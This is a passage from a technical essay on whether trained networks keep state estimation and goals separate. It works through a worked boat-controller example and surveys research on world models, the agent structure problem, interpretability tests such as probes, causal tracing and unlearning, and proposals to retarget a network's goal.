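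In the general case, the optimal code is modular if every possible mixture of the variables meets one condition. The square of the smallest constant the mixture needs, adjusted for correlations between the variables, has to exceed the sum of the squared constants that separate units would need. If even one mixture falls below that sum, the optimal code is at least partly mixed. When all combinations of the variables' extreme values occur, the condition holds however the variables are correlated. In one experiment, removing a single data point changed the optimal code from modular to mixed.

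Dorrell and colleagues found similar patterns in nonlinear networks. One network was given an image with a single bright pixel and trained to output the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the two answers were independent, the network represented them in separate units, but only if training penalized large activations and weights. Removing combinations of extreme values caused much more mixing than correlating the answers while keeping those combinations.

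In another experiment, more relevant to goals, linear recurrent networks had to report their own position and their displacement from a reward as they moved through simulated rooms. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was at one of two fixed places. As long as some rooms had random reward locations, the networks used separate units for position and reward. When every room used the fixed places, individual units responded to both. The researchers use this result to explain why reward locations affected the brain's spatial code differently in recordings from two animal experiments.

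Their simulations also show how a researcher could mistake a modular code for a mixed one. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit represented only one of them. If the researcher knew about only two of the objects, the units for the third would seem to respond to a mixture of those two. State and goal could likewise appear mixed because of a variable that nobody measured.

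The theory suggests that training should pair every extreme of the target with every extreme of the state if the network is to represent the two separately. Very rare pairings may not be enough, because a network that can tolerate small errors will ignore them. The networks in these experiments also had to report both variables, whereas a controller for the boat needs only the difference between the boat's position and the target, and can save energy by representing only that.

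The theory also covers only quantities that vary during training, so it does not apply to a fixed goal such as R in the boat example.

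## What does the form of the optimal solution tell us about the network?

Each of the experiments on trained agents covered only a few networks. A conclusion drawn from the form of the optimal policy would cover every network that computes this policy, including those that nobody has examined. Suppose that the optimal policy is an estimator followed by a control law, and that a network computes it exactly. Some conclusions about the network are then sound and others aren't:

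| Conclusion about the network | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| Its memory differs after any two histories that call for different future behaviour | Yes |
| Its memory determines whatever part of the estimate its future actions depend on | Yes |
| A linear formula recovers the estimate from the activations | Only if the network is linear and its actions depend on the whole estimate |
| Its memory has a minimum size | Yes, but the policy sets the minimum, not the plant |
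| Some units hold the estimate and nothing else | No |
| The goal affects one set of weights and the noise another | No |
| One can edit the goal and leave the estimator's weights alone | No |
| If it has no separate goal component, it has no goal | No |

### What the memory must hold

A network's future actions depend only on its present memory and later readings. If two histories left the memory in the same state, the network would respond identically to all later readings. So if the optimal policy responds differently after two histories, a network that follows it must have different memory states after them.

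This applies even when the current action is the same. Suppose the boat's motor always pushes by 1 towards the course. Estimates of 4 and 1 then both lead to an action of −1, and the predicted positions are 3 and 0. If K is 1/2 and the next reading is −2, the new estimates are 0.5 and −1, so the motor has to push in opposite directions in the two cases. The memory therefore has to hold more than the current action requires.

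An optimal network doesn't have to retain everything about its past readings. In the original boat example with both gains at 1/2, a network that starts from zero ends with an activation of 1 whether it receives readings of 8 and then 0, or 0 and then 2. The best response to any later readings is the same in both cases, so the network can discard the information about which pair it received. A larger network might still keep that information, because the cost function doesn't reward discarding it. An optimal network can also omit a state variable whose estimate never influences the actions, as in one of the examples by Zheng and colleagues.

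Suppose the textbook controller is a minimal linear network with n units, meaning that no smaller linear network computes the same policy. If all readings from now on were zero, its next n actions would determine its current estimate by a linear formula. In any other linear network with the same policy, these actions are linear functions of the activations, so the estimate is too, however many units the network has. If the network has exactly n units, the activations are also a linear function of the estimate, so its memory is the estimate in different coordinates.

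A linear probe will therefore find the estimate in such a network whether or not the network is separable, so the probe's success is not evidence of separability. In a nonlinear network, the formula may be too complicated for a linear probe.

The same reasoning gives the minimum size of the memory. After a single reading of 1, the boat's controller acts with −1/4, then −1/16, then −1/64, each a quarter of the previous action. One stored number is enough to continue this series, but a network without memory would stop after the first action. For larger linear controllers, engineers write the later responses in a table, starting each row one step later than the row above. The number of linearly independent rows is the smallest possible number of units. For the boat, every row is a quarter of the row above, so the minimum is one unit.

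If effort were not penalized, the boat's controller would need no memory, although the boat would still have a position. So a network doesn't necessarily store as many numbers as the plant has state variables. Counting units is also less informative for nonlinear networks, because a single activation of unlimited precision could hold two numbers in alternate digits. But a policy that must distinguish 1,000 kinds of history always needs a memory with at least 1,000 possible states, or about 10 bits.

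### Networks that are only nearly optimal

Few trained networks reach the optimum exactly, and these conclusions weaken quickly for networks that fall short of it. When R = V = 2, the lowest possible cost is 3 per step, and the best controller without memory has a cost of 3.09. A network can therefore come within 3 per cent of the lowest possible cost without keeping a running estimate.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how well an agent must perform before its memory has to encode a given distinction. In each of a series of tests, the agent bets on whether a specified event will occur in the observations that follow a specified sequence of actions. The agent's regret is how far its success rate falls below the best possible rate, as a fraction of that best rate.

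Suppose that the event has a probability of 90 per cent after one history and 10 per cent after another. An agent whose memory is the same after both has to bet in the same way. If it always bets that the event will occur, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time after one history and 10 per cent of the time after the other, when 90 per cent was possible both times. Its regret is 0 in one case and 0.89 in the other, or 0.44 on average. Betting at random doesn't lower this average. In general,

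average regret ≥ q · 2γ/(1 + 2γ)

where γ is the minimum distance of both probabilities from one half, on opposite sides, and q is the proportion of tested cases in which the agent confuses two such histories. An agent with an average regret of 0.02 can confuse 90-to-10 pairs in at most 4.5 per cent of cases. For 55-to-45 pairs, the limit is 22 per cent.

The bound allows agents to act at random and to fail badly on some tests, which makes it more realistic than a theorem about perfect agents. But the tests are prediction tasks by design, and the bet has no effect on the world, so it is not very surprising that an agent must distinguish histories to predict well. The boat's controller is not tested this way, and the version without memory shows that good control can require much less. Nayebi accepts that the necessary structure depends on the tasks, and that no theorem can prove that an agent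 must make distinctions its goals never test.

Nayebi also derives what the paper calls "informational modularity". Suppose half the tests concern the weather and half traffic. With an average regret of 0.02, the agent can confuse 90-to-10 pairs in at most 9 per cent of the cases on either subject. A memory in which every unit mixes weather with traffic can satisfy this limit as easily as one with separate units. Nayebi nevertheless suggests that "modular specialization" should emerge across architectures as AI systems become more capable. The result doesn't support this if "modules" means separate units or weights.

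Nayebi also shows that if two agents' regret approaches zero and their memories make only the distinctions that confident bets require, those memories match up to an invertible recoding. This resembles the change of coordinates between two minimal linear controllers, but the recoding can be nonlinear. A researcher who has found a variable in one agent may therefore need a different method to find it in the other.

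### Recovering a world model from behaviour

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can reconstruct the dynamics of a world from the policy of a sufficiently general agent. The result assumes that the world has a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to another with a probability that doesn't change over time, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives its goal as an input, for example to visit certain states in a certain order. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's probability of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

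The procedure offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose an action in state A leads to state B with probability 0.3. The agent has to return to A and take this action ten times. With its first move, it commits to reaching B either at most r times or more than r times. If r is 2, "at most" has a 38 per cent chance of success, so an optimal agent chooses "more than". If r is 3, the chance for "at most" is 65 per cent, so the agent switches. The switch shows that the median number of successes is 3 out of 10, which puts the probability near 0.3. The researcher only has to observe the agent's first move for each value of r, not the ten attempts.

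If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.3, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.022. Even with δ = 0.5 it is at most 0.029, so an agent that often fails at long tasks can still reveal a fairly accurate model. For a rare event with p = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, however, the bound is about 0.0015, which is more than the probability itself. The bound does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because they can be optimal without their policy revealing anything about the probabilities.

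Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the dynamics with a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose their actions at random and don't see the whole state. For random agents, δ has to be below 1/2, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals and then pursues its choice competently achieves at least half the best success rate, even if it knows nothing about the probability in question.

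Partial observation makes it harder to find out how confident an agent is. Nayebi points out that the best bet on an event is the same whether its probability is 60 or 90 per cent. The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and to vary those odds. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses correctly, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

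### Why this doesn't locate the model

Richens and colleagues apply their procedure to the agent's policy, not its activations. They state that they prove the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it, for instance to plan.

In the extreme case, an agent could be just a table listing the right action for every goal and every history. This agent meets the theorem's conditions, and the procedure recovers all the transition probabilities from it. But the information about each transition is spread over many entries, each of which belongs to one goal. The entries are consistent because they are all correct, even though they don't come from a common estimate. Changing what the table implies about a transition under one goal would leave the entries for the other goals unchanged.

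No real network has room for such a table, and reusing knowledge across goals saves a lot of space. This makes a shared model plausible in a general agent, but the proof doesn't use this argument about space. Richens and colleagues also conclude that the activations of a sufficiently capable agent must encode a world model, since the policy is a function of the activations. This is true of the agent's responses to all its goals taken together, but it doesn't follow that the activations during any single task contain the whole model.

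The procedure also requires the researcher to know the goal. Richens and colleagues compare it with planning, which derives a policy from a world and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a world and a policy. Their procedure derives the world from a goal and a policy. Someone who knows only the policy can't use any of these methods, which is why the boat's controller could be read in two ways, with different sensors and different values of R.

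Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) find the class of goals in the theorem unnatural. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, they ask instead how much a policy optimal for a single reward function reveals about the world. If all possible worlds are equally likely at the outset, the answer in bits is the number of states times the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the dynamics takes 1,900 real numbers.

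Exactly 46 bits are also needed to write down the policy, which is a choice of one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, so the result gives no reason to expect a model of the world in addition to the policy. Harwood and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and say that their result implies nothing about the form of an internal model.

### Units, weights and edits

The boat's network without an action copy is a counterexample to all three conclusions about units, weights and edits, because its only unit is used for both estimation and control, and its memory weight depends on both the noise and the goal.

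Changing only the output weight therefore can't produce the best policy for a new goal. If R rises from 2 to 6 and someone changes only the output weight, from −1/2 to −1/3, the cost is about 4.03 per step, compared with 4 for the best controller, because the memory weight is still set for a motor that pushes harder. The original network's cost would be 4.33, so the edit achieves most of the possible improvement. But the boat's loss is unusually small, and the separation principle doesn't limit the loss for other plants.

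One counterexample shows that a network's separability doesn't follow from the form of its policy, though this doesn't mean that trained networks are usually entangled. A network trained on many goals may well be separable, but the evidence has to come from the network itself or from how it was trained.

### Does a network need a goal component to have a goal?

The lack of a separate goal component also does not show that a network has no goal. No unit in the boat's network holds R, which influences both the memory weight and the output weight. The controller still brings the boat back towards its course after every disturbance, and a controller trained with a higher R does so with less effort. Anyone who denies that the controller has a goal needs a further reason, such as a requirement that goals be explicit or that agents be able to plan.

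The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives an example of an unwritten aim in *Brainstorms* (1978). A chess programmer complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early. One might equally say that the program wanted its queen out. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing in the program specified this tendency, which was a by-product of other rules.

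Suppose the program gave a position a higher score if it had more moves available. The queen can usually make more moves than any other piece, so bringing it out early would raise the score. To remove this tendency, the programmer would have to change a rule that also affects the rooks and bishops. Dennett's example therefore supports attributing aims on the basis of behaviour, but it also shows that there may be no separate item in the program to find and edit. The example is less useful for understanding a system's overall goal, since chess programs usually contain an explicit formula for scoring positions.

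Fodor, whose theory of explicit mental representations Dennett was criticising, replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a mind needn't explicitly represent the rules it follows, but must explicitly represent the thoughts it applies them to. By this standard, the boat's estimate has to be explicit, but the control gain can be implicit in the way the network turns estimates into actions.

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that everyday psychology treats beliefs as discrete. On this view, a person can gain or lose a single belief, and if someone had two reasons for going to the office, it makes sense to ask which one made them go.

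Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, 4 hidden units and one output to judge whether 16 sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. Its knowledge of the sentences was spread across its weights. A second network, trained on the same sentences and one more, had different weights throughout, and no identifiable part corresponded to the additional sentence. It also did not seem to make sense to ask which of the stored sentences had caused a particular answer. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs in the everyday sense.

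Much the same argument would apply to goals. Ramsey and colleagues observed that individual beliefs were hard to find in their networks. To conclude that there were no beliefs, they needed the further premise that a belief must be a discrete part with its own causal role. Critics have questioned both that premise and the claim that distributed networks lack such parts.

The philosopher Andy Clark replied in *Connectionist Minds* (1990) that single units and weights are the wrong level at which to look for discreteness. Cluster analysis, which groups inputs by the activations they produce, can reveal orderly categories in a network whose individual units have no clear meaning. A difficulty with this reply is that beliefs persist after the activations have changed. This is especially serious for fixed goals, which influence the boat's network through its weights.

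In *On the Projectable Predicates of Connectionist Psychology* (1995), Paul Smolensky looked for beliefs in properties of a network's weights taken together. For example, suppose a network multiplies each of two inputs by a weight, adds the results, and treats a sentence as true if the total is positive. It will treat a sentence with the inputs (2, 1) as true whenever twice the first weight plus the second is positive. This is a definite fact about the network, but it depends on both weights and isn't located in either one.

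In *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology* (1994), Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel attacked the causal part of the argument. Ramsey and colleagues had assumed that when the units and weights that store one belief are active, every other belief they store is active too. Forster and Saidel gave a counterexample, and the tiny network is another. Suppose its weights are (3, −1), the sum of (2, 1), which stores A, and (1, −2), which stores B. Each sentence then has a total of 5. When the input is A, the part that stores B contributes 2·1 + 1·(−2) = 0, so it doesn't affect the answer, even though both weights are in use.

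This reply applies to editing beliefs as well as to having them. Changing the weights from (3, −1) to (2, 1) reduces B's total to 0 and leaves A's at 5. Shared weights therefore don't rule out a selective change, but both weights have to change in the right proportion. The network also needs enough capacity. If it stored a third sentence, that sentence's inputs would be a combination of the other two sentences' inputs, and changing the answer to B alone would generally be impossible.

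### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like architecture?

Scott Garrabrant, who researches the theory of agents, asked this question in 2019. *Agent structure problem* describes the idea as a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Garrabrant suggested that an agent-like architecture might be one that has a world model and a goal, and searches for an output that the model predicts will achieve the goal. He thought the question was poorly specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms in a way that made the answer both "yes" and useful.

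The obvious counterexample to Garrabrant's conjecture that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture is a giant look-up table, which could behave like an agent without modelling or searching for anything. Garrabrant did not accept this counterexample as it stands, because the only way to produce such a table might be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. His longer version of the conjecture allows the architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

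The boat's network could satisfy this version through its training. The training program contains R explicitly in its cost function and searches for weights that lower the cost. The finished network doesn't contain R explicitly or search for weights. Allowing for causal history therefore makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful to someone who wants to edit the network, because the explicit goal may exist only in the training program.

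Someone replying to Garrabrant listed four ingredients of agent-like behaviour: information about the world, information about the effects of actions, a way to use both to choose actions, and a tendency to carry them out. The same person doubted that these had to be recognizable parts of a design, since they could also arise as side effects. In a separate discussion of agency, one commenter reserved the word "agent" for systems that learn, so a training process could be an agent but the fixed policy it produced could not. The post that started that discussion gave ant colonies as an example of agent-like behaviour without an agent-like architecture, either in the colonies or in the evolution that produced them. Garrabrant wanted a definition broad enough to include evolution.

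*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) revived the question, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) asked instead under what conditions the implication holds. The discussion of Wentworth's piece includes two possible counterexamples. A nuclear bomb very reliably disorders distant objects, but so many arrangements count as disordered that reaching one takes little steering. A pathogen makes a whole population cough without planning, although one might argue that something with goals must have built it.

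In the same discussion, Alex Flint raised a case closer to estimators and controllers. In some agents, world modelling and planning could both be forms of gradient descent. Such an agent might use the same machinery for both, so it would have a world model and a search but no clear boundary between them.

A general criterion for agents, and a goal inside a network, would both be easier to find if agents always kept their world models and values apart. *Defining agents* proposes looking for a formal test of whether a system contains an agent, and says this would probably involve finding where the system represents its world model and values. That could then help people redirect the system's search towards a different goal. But finding an agent and finding its values can be separate tasks. Observers can tell from the boat's behaviour that its controller keeps returning it to its course, without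 finding any place where the controller stores that goal.

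## How can a split be tested in a particular network?

Neither the optimal policy nor the architecture determines how a particular network is organised, so finding out requires experiments on the network itself. If the boat's controller receives an action copy, an unusually direct experiment is to falsify the copy and observe the next action.

### A false action copy

Take the two agents whose gains are swapped, which act identically after the same readings. Suppose that both have an action copy and the separable weights. During a voyage, an experimenter adds 1 to the copy, so that the memory unit receives −1, for example, when the motor delivered −2. The predicted position is then 1 too high. The next reading removes a fraction K of this error, so the estimate ends up 1 − K too high and the next action changes by

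−L·(1 − K).

This is −1/3 for the agent with K = 1/3 and L = 1/2, and −1/6 for the agent with K = 1/2 and L = 1/3. A false sensor reading would not distinguish the two agents, because adding 1 to the reading changes the next action by −K·L, which is −1/6 for both.

The test can also show that a network isn't separable. A false 1 changes the action by −L·d, where d is the weight on the copy. When both gains are 1/2, the action changes by −1/4 in the separable network, by 0 in the network that ignores the copy, and by +1/4 in the network that runs all its memory through the copy.

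The expected response is weaker evidence. The agent with the poor sensor could instead have a memory weight of 1/2 and a copy weight of 1/3, which are also optimal and would give a response of −1/6. An experimenter who assumed the weights were separable would conclude that R is 6, although the agent trained with R = 2. This network is identical to the other agent's separable network except for the scale of its memory unit.

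A nonlinear network could also react strangely to a copy that contradicts its readings, since this never happened during training. Small errors of several sizes are therefore safer than one large error. In bigger controllers, the experimenter has to find the pathway that accounts for the controller's action. *Internal feedback in the cortical perception-action loop enables fast and accurate behavior* describes three internal feedback pathways: this one, one that predicts how the state would develop without noise or action, and one that predicts which sensory signals will arrive.

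None of the studies discussed here falsified the copy in a trained network. The faster joystick in the steering experiments also made the copy misleading, but by changing the plant.

Falsifying the action copy is only possible in a network that receives one as input. Whether an agent has this input is a design choice. For example, *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that know their past actions with agents that have to infer them from observations. The second kind needs more computation because it has to estimate past states separately for every policy it might be following. In animals, the input may not exist. Baltieri and Buckley note that several neuroscientists have challenged both the definition and the plausibility of efference copies.

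### Decoding a variable

A probe can find the boat's estimated position even in an entangled network, so finding it doesn't show that the network is split. Finding the target in the estimator doesn't show that the network is entangled either. A separable estimator shouldn't depend on the target, but a competent controller keeps the boat near its target, so a probe could use a good estimate of the boat's position to predict the target even if the estimator is perfectly separable.

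Replaying a voyage avoids this problem. The researcher records the readings and action copies, then feeds the same recording to the network twice with different targets. A separable estimator has the same activations both times. But in the network that subtracts the target from each reading, with both gains at 1/2, raising the target from 3 to 8 lowers the activation by 2.5 at the next reading. This test only works if the network receives the goal as an input, so it can't be used for a fixed R.

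Probes are also a poor guide to where behaviour can be controlled. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They fitted a probe to each head to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Shifting these heads' activations in the "truthful" direction made the model's answers more truthful. The same procedure worked much less well on 16 random heads, which seemed to confirm that the probes had found the right heads.

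Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads often did as well as those chosen by probing, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. Of 24 single heads they tried at random, five were each enough on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe. The heads chosen by probing kept only a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions.

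Adding a constant to the memory unit's activation makes the boat settle on a different course, even in a network that has never had a variable target. An edit can therefore change something that isn't stored where the edit is made.

### Replacing activations

Transplanting an activation from one run into another shows whether the network uses it, but not whether it serves only one purpose. If the target varies, the transplant can test this too. Suppose L is 1/2, and a researcher takes the memory unit's activation from a voyage with an estimated position of 5 and a target of 3, and puts it into a voyage with a target of 8. If the unit holds only the position, the action is −1/2·(5 − 8) = 1.5, towards the new target. If it holds the distance from the target, the transplanted value is 5 − 3 = 2 and the action is −1/2·2 = −1, away from the new target.

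In language models, the best-known version of this method is causal tracing. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding noise to the model's representation of the name reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the probability returns. If much of it returns, those layers seem to carry the fact.

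Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether such layers are also the best place to change the fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, recalled correctly, and edited each fact at several layers so that the model would give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, the editing method's default, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to change (correlation −0.13).

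One reason is that this editing method averaged over 96 per cent success at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer then explained less of the variation in success, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

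Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override information from others. They conclude that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. They tested only short factual prompts on two models.

Later work has found a closer match between tracing and editing success in some cases. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. These correlations are across layers. But Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing helps predict editing success for individual facts once the layer is known, so even 0.98 doesn't contradict their result.

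The location can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing placed the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20 for three different sentences. It might also be better to trace something other than the model's output. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) also considers the layers where a probe for an athlete's sport rapidly becomes more accurate, since the model seems to look up the fact there. It doesn't rely on output-based tracing alone because edits guided by that method might be less robust when someone extracts the fact in another way.

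### Disabling parts

Researchers can also switch off parts of a system and see which abilities disappear. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, did this in a simulation of an early video game console's processor, a chip that engineers understand completely. They disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Of the transistors, 1,565 were needed for none of the games, 1,560 for all three, and 385 for only one or two, so some seemed specific to *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*.

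Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that the games happen to use differently. They suggest the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation. For a controller, this means testing estimation and control separately rather than observing only whether the boat stays on course.

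Neuropsychologists have traditionally taken a double dissociation as evidence of separate modules. In a double dissociation, damage in one place impairs the first of two abilities more than the second, and damage in another place does the reverse. Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that showed this pattern for abstract and concrete words, though it had no separate parts for them. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. According to Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, it had 32 units for spelling, 98 for meaning and 61 for pronunciation, with groups of 10 units in between, and was trained on 40 words.

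Removing connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired the reading of abstract words. Removing connections to a group of "clean-up" units, which help the network settle on a meaning, mainly impaired the reading of concrete words. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections and depended less on the direct ones. Human patients show the same contrast. One could read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, while another could read 13 per cent of abstract words and 67 per cent of concrete words.

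Bullinaria replies that the dispute is mainly about whether to call the two damaged places "modules", since they contribute differently to the two kinds of word. In his work with Nick Chater, double dissociations in small networks became single ones as the networks grew, because a single unit no longer had much influence on the output. Avoiding such artefacts could take tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of units. But Bullinaria also describes how general damage to a fully distributed network can produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones.

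Apparent double dissociations can also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes those found in a network with a single mechanism to the tails of a bell curve, because among many damaged networks a few will show an extreme pattern in either direction. Chater concludes that double dissociation isn't a generally reliable way to reveal cognitive structure, and that researchers have to judge each case alongside other evidence.

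An estimator and a control law shouldn't produce a double dissociation, because damage to the estimator also makes control worse. The useful test is only whether the estimate stays accurate when the control law is disabled. Suppose someone disconnects the boat's motor and ties the boat up at a distance of 8. If both gains are 1/2, the separable network's activation settles at 8 on average, while the activation of the network without an action copy settles at about 5.33. The researcher has to interpret the activation with a probe fitted on normal voyages, because a new probe could hide the error, as in the joystick test.

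### Moving a part into another network

If two agents have separable networks and the same sensor but different goals, their control laws should be interchangeable, provided their memory units use the same scale. For V = 2, a separable network trained with R = 2 then becomes optimal for R = 6 when it receives the output weight of a network trained with R = 6. If the second network's memory unit holds twice the estimate, its output weight is −1/6 instead of −1/3, and the swap fails even though both networks are separable.

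Model stitching handles such differences by placing a trained conversion layer between the front of one network and the end of another. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that this layer must be flexible enough to translate between the networks without giving the combined network more capacity than its parts had. For the boat, even a single trainable number is too flexible if it is trained on the cost. Multiplying the transplanted output weight by this number amounts to training a new output weight, so any nonzero transplanted weight would work.

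A better method is to fit the conversion to the activations. The researcher gives both networks the same recorded readings and action copies, and looks for a factor that turns one network's activations into the other's. An exact factor exists for the two separable networks but not for the networks without a copy, because their memory weights differ (1/4 and 1/3).

Transplants are easier between networks with a common origin. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026), a study of how language models revise text after feedback, moves weights and activations between a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions, without assuming that corresponding layers do the same job in different model families. It evaluates single revisions separately from full sequences, since a transplant can change the next step without improving the final result.

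### Changing the noise or the cost and retraining

In the boat's separable network, a new cost should change only the output weight, and a new sensor should change only the other three weights. One might therefore test for a split by changing R, retraining the network briefly and checking which weights change.

Gradient descent doesn't confine its changes to one side of this division. If R is raised to 6 in the separable network for R = V = 2, the first step changes the input, output, memory and copy weights in the ratio 7 : 6 : 2 : 1. The input weight changes most, although it belongs to the estimator, because reducing either the input weight or the output weight makes the controller gentler. These changes would make a separable network look entangled, and further training could in fact entangle it.

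In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) show how little one can learn from seeing which weights change in a language model. They trained models on personal details of invented people, whom they divided into groups. Each group's details could change only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew where the details were. They then applied methods for making the model forget some of the people, including one that was given the right weights.

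In the smaller model, the best existing method removed email addresses almost as well as the informed one. But when a random weight that stored the details was paired with a random weight that didn't, the first could be picked out from the method's changes only 51.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. The informed method scored 91.5 per cent, and later training brought back fewer of the addresses it had removed. Randomly scattered weights may be harder to find than a component that formed naturally, so the result doesn't show that retraining can never locate anything.

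A better test, suggested earlier for the steering agents, is to freeze the supposed estimator, change the goal and retrain only the control law. When R rises to 6, the boat's separable network reaches the optimal cost of 4, while the network without a copy reaches about 4.01. But retraining only the separable network's input weight also gives 4.01. As with Wang and Veitch's random heads, successfully retraining one part of a network is weak evidence until the researcher has tried retraining other parts. In an easy control problem, the differences may be too small to measure.

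*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) made a comparison of this kind in agents based on language models, using human corrections of their mistakes. It compared training all layers with training only those that earlier interventions had identified as important. In one model, this restriction reduced the number of trainable parameters from 15 million to 3.3 million. Restricted training had mixed results across five model families. The paper had set out two rules in advance for predicting where it would work, and both failed.

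Side effects can provide better evidence of separation. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026) trained six language models on the same Wikipedia articles. They used a form of gradient routing for different lengths of time to separate biology from other knowledge, then made each model forget biology. With two unlearning methods, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the most entangled one for the same amount of forgetting. With a third method, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller and the error ranges overlapped.

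The training could have changed other properties of the models, and the experiment separated one body of knowledge from another rather than knowledge from a goal. But one could test a controller in a similar way, by changing its goal and measuring how much its estimates deteriorate.

### When is a network separable?

A network should pass several tests before it is called separable, because an entangled network can pass one of them. The agent with a memory weight of 1/2 and a copy weight of 1/3 responded to the false copy just as a separable network would. But with its motor disconnected and the boat tied up at 8, its activation settled at about 5.33. During normal voyages its activation was the best estimate of the boat's distance, so the gap between 5.33 and 8 shows that the network is entangled.

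For a larger network, the researcher should first name the parts that supposedly do the estimating and the control, then test them on new data. If the network is split this way, replaying the same readings and action copies under different goals should leave the estimator's activations unchanged. A false action copy should shift the estimate by the predicted amount, and disabling the control law should leave the estimate accurate, as measured by the old probe.

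Retraining would be the decisive test. For each of many new goals, retraining the control law with the estimator frozen should produce a policy as good as that of a new network trained for that goal. If the sensor changes, retraining only the estimator should be enough. Retraining other parts of the same size should do measurably worse. Otherwise, the experiment doesn't favour the proposed split.

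Even then, the claim covers only the conditions tested. A network might be separable for R between 2 and 6 but lack a variable that a different kind of goal requires. In a nonlinear network, the split could also fail in states the agent rarely visits. Further training can make the result out of date, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) discusses the risks of relying on a fixed map of a language model's components while training continues. A careful claim about the boat would therefore be that its network is separable when effort weight and sensor noise are both between 2 and 6, with the network weights it had when the researcher tested it.

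## Can a network's goal be changed if it has no separate goal component?

A network's goal can often be changed even if it has no separate goal component, although some changes are much harder without one. Developers might want to change a finished network's goal because they specified the wrong one, training on the right one produced another, or their own wishes have changed. Goal retargeting would do this by editing the network's internals while keeping its knowledge and skill. The best-known proposal for this assumes that a capable network has something close to a separate goal.

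### Just Retarget the Search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposes that developers "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that an AI will have an internal concept of whatever its developers want it to aim for, such as human values or what the user intends. He also assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search inside the network, which takes in a goal and returns a plan for achieving it. Developers with good enough tools for reading networks would find the concept and the search, then rewire the search so that the concept became its goal.

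This would solve inner alignment, the problem that a network may pursue something other than what its developers trained it to pursue. The developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the plan robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also expects that developers would have to build the target from the AI's concepts instead of finding it ready-made, and repeat the edit during training while the search was still forming.

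The assumption about concepts requires a representation precise enough to use as a goal, but it doesn't require a split. A network learns a concept only as precisely as its training requires, so its concept of "what the user intends" might predict users' reactions well and still be too vague to serve as a goal.

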